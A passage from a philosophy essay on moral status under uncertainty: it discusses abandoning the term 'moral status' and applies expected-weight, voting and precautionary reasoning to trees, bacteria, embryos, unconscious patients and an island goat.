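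Comparisons between species can also imply, without stating it, that psychological features are necessary for moral status. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong consider the principle that the concern we owe a being is proportional to its capacity for pleasant and unpleasant experiences, and assume that an insect has at least a millionth of a human's capacity. There are about 10<sup>19</sup> insects, so together they would deserve at least as much concern as 10<sup>13</sup> people, more than a thousand times the number of people alive. Insect welfare might then be our most important moral concern.

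If concern is strictly proportional to the capacity for feeling, a being without that capacity deserves none, so the principle excludes oaks even though it does not mention them. It also implies that nothing else about human beings adds to the concern we owe them. A neutral principle would give each being *a* claim in proportion to its capacity for feeling, without ruling out claims on other grounds. The calculation would then no longer settle what to do, because humans might have such claims.

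Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong disagree about how to respond to such arguments. One is tempted to conclude that humanity does not deserve the priority it usually gets, while the other would rather change the principles that lead to that conclusion. One way to change them would be to adopt a neutral principle, but this might not help humans. Insects are alive too, and if being alive gives each of them even a slight additional claim, their combined claim could be enormous.

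### Doing without the term

Benjamin Sachs and Oscar Horta have argued that philosophers should stop using the concept of moral status. If the concept causes the difficulty, nobody needs the four options. Shepherd takes a more moderate position in *Consciousness and Moral Status*, where he treats the term as a placeholder. On his view, saying that something has moral status means that there are reasons to treat it in certain ways, without specifying what those reasons are or why they exist. He quotes David DeGrazia, who calls the term a "convenient shorthand" for claims about what we owe to different sorts of beings and why.

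Because "moral status" is shorthand for reasons to treat a being in certain ways, we can state those reasons directly. Instead of saying that a dog has moral status, we can say that there is a reason not to kick it, because kicking hurts, and a reason not to leave it alone all day, because it gets lonely. Different features can support different reasons, so we don't need to find a single ground for everything we owe to a being. We also don't need to decide how many forms of moral status there are. Quinn's two parts of morality become two sorts of reason, and a third could be added if someone made a good case for it.

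However, Taylor and Smithies would still disagree about oaks, now over whether there is any reason to water an oak for the oak's own sake. To show that there is no such reason, Smithies would have to rule out every possible source of one, so he would still be defending the same claim about necessity.

Giving up the term "moral status" would also make it harder to express the idea that people are equal. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports the common view that killing a person is equally wrong whatever her age, intelligence or temperament. Those who use the term can simply say that everyone has the same moral status, and apply this to killing, dangerous experiments and much else. If we instead list features and the reasons they support, and the features come in degrees, we would naturally expect the reasons to come in degrees too. Someone who has given up the term can deny that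 the reasons do, but may have to argue the point separately for each kind of treatment.

What replaces talk of moral status also matters. Shepherd proposes that an entity has moral status if and only if it has *non-derivative* value, which is value that does not depend on its connection to something else of value. He leaves open whether rivers and great works of art have moral status. On this definition *Guernica* probably does, although few people think that burning it would wrong the painting. Someone who stops talking about moral status still has to choose between asking whether the last redwood has non-derivative value and asking whether anyone owes it anything.

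## Decisions under uncertainty about non-psychological grounds

Forestry offices have to rule on felling applications, and fertility clinics have to decide what to do with frozen embryos that patients no longer need, even while philosophers remain undecided about whether oaks or embryos have moral status. Refusing an application may put a sawmill out of business, and storing embryos indefinitely costs money that a clinic could spend on patients. Whatever the offices and clinics decide, they give some weight, possibly zero, to the possibility that trees or embryos matter.

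Giving a being no moral weight is hard to justify for anyone who is undecided about whether it has moral standing. In *Moral Circle Explosion*, the philosopher Jeff Sebo imagines someone who is 90% confident in a theory that permits a certain killing and 10% confident in a theory that forbids it. He thinks it would be wrong to go ahead as if the second theory were certainly false. Sebo believes that only sentient beings have moral standing, but because he might be mistaken, he concludes that he should give non-sentient living things at least some consideration.

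### Multiplying probability by weight

One way to decide how much consideration a being is owed is to calculate its *expected weight*, the probability that it has moral status multiplied by how much it would matter if it did. Chalmers reasoned this way when he chose to spare a planet of zombies rather than one chicken, because even a one-in-a-thousand chance that zombies matter gives a whole planet of them a large expected weight.

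In *Moral uncertainty and human embryo experimentation*, Oddie applies the method to uncertainty about values rather than facts. The owner of a sick monkey can give it one drug that would save its life but leave it in some pain, or another that would kill it painlessly. She knows what each drug does, but not how much a monkey's life matters. She thinks there is a two-thirds chance that killing it is like killing a human infant and a one-third chance that it is like killing a cockroach. Oddie treats these possible values like possible outcomes and averages them, weighted by their probabilities. Her choice can then be justified even if it turns out to be wrong, as long as her ignorance is not her fault.

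The same calculation for trees needs three inputs. The first is a rough estimate of a real number, and the other two are purely illustrative:

- There are three trillion trees.
- There is a 1% chance that trees matter for their own sake because they are alive.
- If they do, each tree matters one-millionth as much as a person.

If trees matter, and each matters a millionth as much as a person, the world's three trillion trees together matter as much as three million people. Multiplying by a 1% probability that trees matter gives an expected weight of 30,000 people. Either all trees have moral status or none do, so someone who destroyed every tree would have a 99% chance of wronging no tree and a 1% chance of doing something as bad as killing three million people.

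### How much the answer depends on the inputs

Each row of the table changes one thing and leaves the rest of the example as it was.

| Change | Expected weight of all trees |
|---|---|
| None | 30,000 people |
| The chance that trees matter is 0.1% | 3,000 people |
| Each tree would matter a thousandth as much as a person | 30 million people |
| Each tree would matter a billionth as much as a person | 30 people |
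| Conscious beings also count 1,000 times more | 30 people |
| Conscious beings have absolute priority | Less than one person |

The last two rows extend the two versions of Birch's priority for conscious beings to trees. A finite multiplier only reduces the trees' weight, while absolute priority removes the result.

Giving conscious beings absolute priority prevents trees from outweighing people only for someone who is certain of that priority. Suppose a planner thinks that, if trees matter at all, there is a 90% chance that conscious beings have absolute priority over them and a 10% chance that they don't. The trees' expected weight is then 3,000 people. Absolute priority also has the odd consequence that nobody should ever drive out to water a dying oak for the oak's sake, because driving slightly endangers pedestrians and no benefit to an oak can outweigh any danger to a conscious being.

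One could also deny that small claims add up. *Will Humanity Ever Fully Include the Nonhuman World in Its Moral Circle*, a Literary Hub excerpt from Sebo's book *The Moral Circle* (2025), describes a view on which one migraine is worse than any number of mild headaches because it is worse than each of them. One person would likewise outweigh any number of trees. But this view seems to imply that a future with ten very happy people is better than one with ten billion happy people. Sebo stays neutral about whether claims add up.

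### Where the probabilities and weights come from

Nobody has a record of which moral theories turned out to be true, so their probabilities can't be estimated the way an insurer estimates the chance of a house fire from past fires. In *Jeff Sebo* (2025), an interview on the podcast Examining Ethics, Sebo considers the objection that moral uncertainty cannot sensibly be treated as a kind of risk if ethics only expresses people's deepest values. He replies that people can be unsure what their deepest values are, so they can still bet on what they would think if they were better informed and more consistent. His reply explains what a 1% chance could mean, but not how anyone could tell 1% from 0.01%. Using the lower figure would reduce the trees' expected weight from 30,000 people to 300.

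Sebo offers some evidence for taking the possibility seriously. Every generation so far has made serious moral mistakes, and he thinks people have more often excluded beings that matter than included things that don't. But his examples of progress concern humans and animals, nearly all of which clearly have minds or might have them. The examples are good evidence that people overlook minds they find inconvenient, but much weaker evidence that something without a mind can matter.

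The weights raise a different problem. Taylor holds that an oak and a person have equal inherent worth. Including his theory in the calculation requires deciding whether it raises oaks to the level persons have on other theories or lowers persons closer to the level of oaks. If it raises oaks, each tree counts as one person, and a 1% chance that Taylor is right gives the world's trees the expected weight of 30 billion people, several times the number alive. If it lowers persons to a millionth of their usual weight, the trees' expected weight is again 30,000 people. Taylor's theory is compatible with either choice. He might also reject both calculations, since his principles do not simply add up lives.

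MacAskill (2019) argues in *Practical Ethics Given Moral Uncertainty* that one can't move straight from moral uncertainty to practical conclusions, because people can reasonably compare moral theories in several ways. Averaging over these comparisons doesn't help much. If a planner gives only a 1% chance to the reading of Taylor that raises the moral status of oaks, that reading still adds the equivalent of 300 million people to the total, which outweighs everything else. MacAskill accepts that the comparison with the highest stakes may often decide the matter, but worries that letting it do so is fanatical when that comparison is very unlikely to be correct.

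*Moral Uncertainty* (MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord 2020) explores an analogy with voting, for use when moral theories rank options but don't specify how much better one is than another. In a simple version, each theory gets votes in proportion to its probability. If sentientism had more than half the probability, it would win whenever it favoured an option, and biocentrism would decide only the cases in which sentientism was indifferent. This avoids fanaticism, but a planner would have to ignore a 40% chance that felling a forest was monstrous if there was a 60% chance that felling it was slightly better than leaving it.

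### Very small chances and very large numbers

Suppose there are 10<sup>30</sup> bacteria, each with a one-in-a-billion chance of having moral status and, if it does, a billionth of a person's weight. Their combined expected weight equals that of 10<sup>12</sup> people, more than a hundred times the world's population. Sebo has called a similar problem about microbes that might be sentient "Pascal's bugging". According to Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong, he thinks there are practical reasons not to put microbes first. For example, humans who survive long enough might settle the galaxy and create far more microbes. It is strange to justify taking antibiotics this way, and the justification would fail if space travel turned out to be impossible.

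A more natural response is to ignore very small chances. In *The Edge of the Moral Circle*, Sebo (2024) argues that anything with at least a one-in-a-thousand chance of mattering deserves some consideration, and leaves open what to do about a chance of one in a million. The trees in the example are above this threshold, and the bacteria are far below it.

But the result can depend on which chances one adds. Suppose there is a 0.06% chance that plants matter just because they are alive, and another 0.06% chance that they matter because they can feel. Neither chance reaches one in a thousand, but their sum does. Sebo counts both kinds of uncertainty. In his book, Birch counts only uncertainty about sentience, and Sebo reports that Birch has expressed doubts about adding moral uncertainty. On Birch's approach, even strong arguments for biocentrism could not make a plant a candidate for protection.

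### Precaution

*The Moral Problem of Other Minds* (Sebo 2018) distinguishes three principles for treating beings that may or may not be sentient. An *incautionary* principle permits people to treat them as if they were not sentient. A *precautionary* principle requires people to treat them as if they were. An *expected value* principle multiplies the probability that they are sentient by the value they would have if they were. Sebo finds the last two more plausible. The same three options apply to uncertainty about whether life is a ground of moral status. In the tree example, the incautionary principle gives the trees no weight, the precautionary principle gives them the weight of three million people, and the expected value principle gives them the weight of 30,000.

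Ordinary expected-value reasoning isn't especially cautious, although people often describe it that way. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong distinguish it from caution with an example. Giving up 1 unit to avoid a 1% chance of losing 1,000 isn't especially cautious, because the expected loss is 10. Giving up 10 units to avoid a 1% chance of losing 500 is, because the expected loss is only 5. Precaution is a distinct policy only if it sometimes recommends giving up more than the expected loss.

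They apply this to Kate Bainbridge, whose story opens Birch's *The Edge of Sentience*. Her doctors wrongly assumed that she was unconscious and intubated her for months without sedation. Precautionary reasoning would have led them to sedate her, but so would a rough expected-value calculation, since even a small chance of such suffering outweighed the downsides of sedation. Her case therefore supports taking small chances seriously, but it does not show that anyone should give them more weight than an expected-value calculation would.

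It is also unclear which mistake to guard against. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong point out that one can be cautious about hurting fish or about taking away the livelihoods of people who catch them. Banning embryo research protects embryos but takes risks with patients who might have benefited. Sebo argues that treating a subject as an object is worse than treating an object as a subject. That is true when nothing else is at stake, but caring for an object often means doing less for some subject. Small costs also add up. In MacAskill's example, a vegetarian diet that cost $1.53 a week more than the alternative would cost about $3,200 more over 40 years, which was then one estimate of the cost of doing as much good as saving a life in a poor country.

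Precaution is impossible to follow if taken literally. In two chapter titles of his book, Sebo writes that if you might matter, we should assume you do, and that if we might be affecting you, we should assume we are. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong reply that a one-in-a-trillion chance of harm is too small to justify assuming it, and that some possible harms exclude one another, since a victim who dies now cannot suffer later. They doubt that Sebo means the titles literally, because he thinks it is often permissible to neglect the microbes in his body.

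### Protecting forests

Theories of moral status rarely disagree about whether to protect a forest, because so many people and animals depend on it. Sebo likewise argues that people may have strong duties to protect rivers whether or not rivers have moral standing. Based on the numbers above, the trees' own claim seems to add little. If every tree died, billions of people would be in danger, and adding the trees' expected weight of 30,000 people would hardly change how bad that was.

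Birch wants panels of citizens to decide which precautions are proportionate, and Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong expect such panels to favour humans. They imagine giving each species seats according to its numbers, its chance of being sentient and how sentient it would be. If insects have a 10% chance of having a millionth of human sentience, they would get about a hundred seats for every human seat. By a similar rule, the world's trees would get no seats on a panel of 450. Someone who accepts these inputs should worry much more about misjudging insects' minds than about wrongly assuming that trees need minds to have moral status.

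The trees' claim could still matter when nobody else has much at stake. But with the same inputs, a wood of 10,000 trees has an expected weight of only one ten-thousandth of a person, so even a small benefit to people could justify felling it.

### Embryos, unconscious patients and goats

Embryos are a harder case because the theories that include them usually give them full moral status. Oddie concludes that justifying experiments on embryos takes benefits of the same order as justifying comparable experiments on people who have not consented. If killing an unwilling person in an experiment would be justified only if it saved a million others, then killing an embryo with a 10% chance of the same status would have to save about 100,000. Someone who is 90% confident in sentientism would therefore have to oppose nearly all such research. This conclusion depends heavily on treating a moral prohibition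 as a very large weight, which many people who accept the prohibition would reject.

The Catholic Church has used uncertainty itself as an argument. *Moral uncertainty in bioethical argumentation* (Żuradzki, 2014) shows that the Church avoids saying in its documents when an embryo receives a soul. In a 1974 declaration, the Church held that even if there is doubt about whether the embryo is a person, it is a grave sin "to dare to risk murder". In later documents it added that the mere probability that the embryo is a person is enough to prohibit killing it. This rule is precautionary because it applies whatever the size of the probability.

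Żuradzki also describes a difficulty for people who say that embryos have full status. Between 50% and 80% of embryos die naturally within hours or days of conception, more than 200 million a year. If embryos had a 10% chance of full status, these deaths would have the same expected weight as the deaths of 20 million people, yet hardly anyone calls for a global research programme to prevent them. Opponents of embryo research can answer that killing is worse than letting die. That may justify opposing the research first, but people who believed there was a 10% chance that 200 million children were dying every year would surely want to do something about it. Żuradzki thinks that uncertainty sometimes justifies caution but cannot justify a ban on research that destroys embryos.

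When patients are thought to be permanently unconscious, it is often uncertain both whether they are sentient and whether they would have moral status if they were not. Birch thinks that policy should treat people diagnosed as in a "persistent vegetative state" as possibly sentient. To isolate the second doubt, suppose that six patients will certainly never be conscious again, and that there is a 20% chance that each still has full status because she is human and that staying alive is good for her. A hospital can use a ventilator to save either all six or one conscious patient. The six have an expected weight of 1.2 people, so expected weight narrowly favours saving them, although a sentientist would save the conscious patient. If there were only one unconscious patient, expected weight would favour the conscious one, while precaution would treat the two as equals.

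Culling animals to protect plants kills beings that clearly matter for the sake of things that may not. Suppose a goat on an island matters a hundredth as much as a person and will eat 100,000 seedlings unless a warden shoots it. If each seedling has the same chance of mattering and the same weight as the trees above, a million seedlings would match the goat, so the warden should spare it. Under precaution, 10,000 seedlings would be enough, so the warden should shoot it.

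| Decision | Ignore the possibility | Use expected weight | Treat the possibility as certain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear a forest that many people and animals need, for a small profit | No | No | No |
| Destroy an embryo for research that may help a few patients | Yes | No | No |
| Save one conscious patient or six permanently unconscious ones | The one | The six | The six |
| Shoot the goat for the seedlings' own sake | No | No | Yes |

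Wardens who shoot goats to protect seedlings usually have reasons that don't depend on the seedlings' own moral status. The seedlings may be the last of their species, or birds may need them for shelter. The birds' moral claim depends on their having minds, and the loss of a plant species may make the world worse without wronging any plant. Someone who thinks there is only a 1% chance that seedlings have moral status could be 80% sure that the extinction of their species would make the world worse. That loss could justify the cull even if the seedlings' own claims could not.
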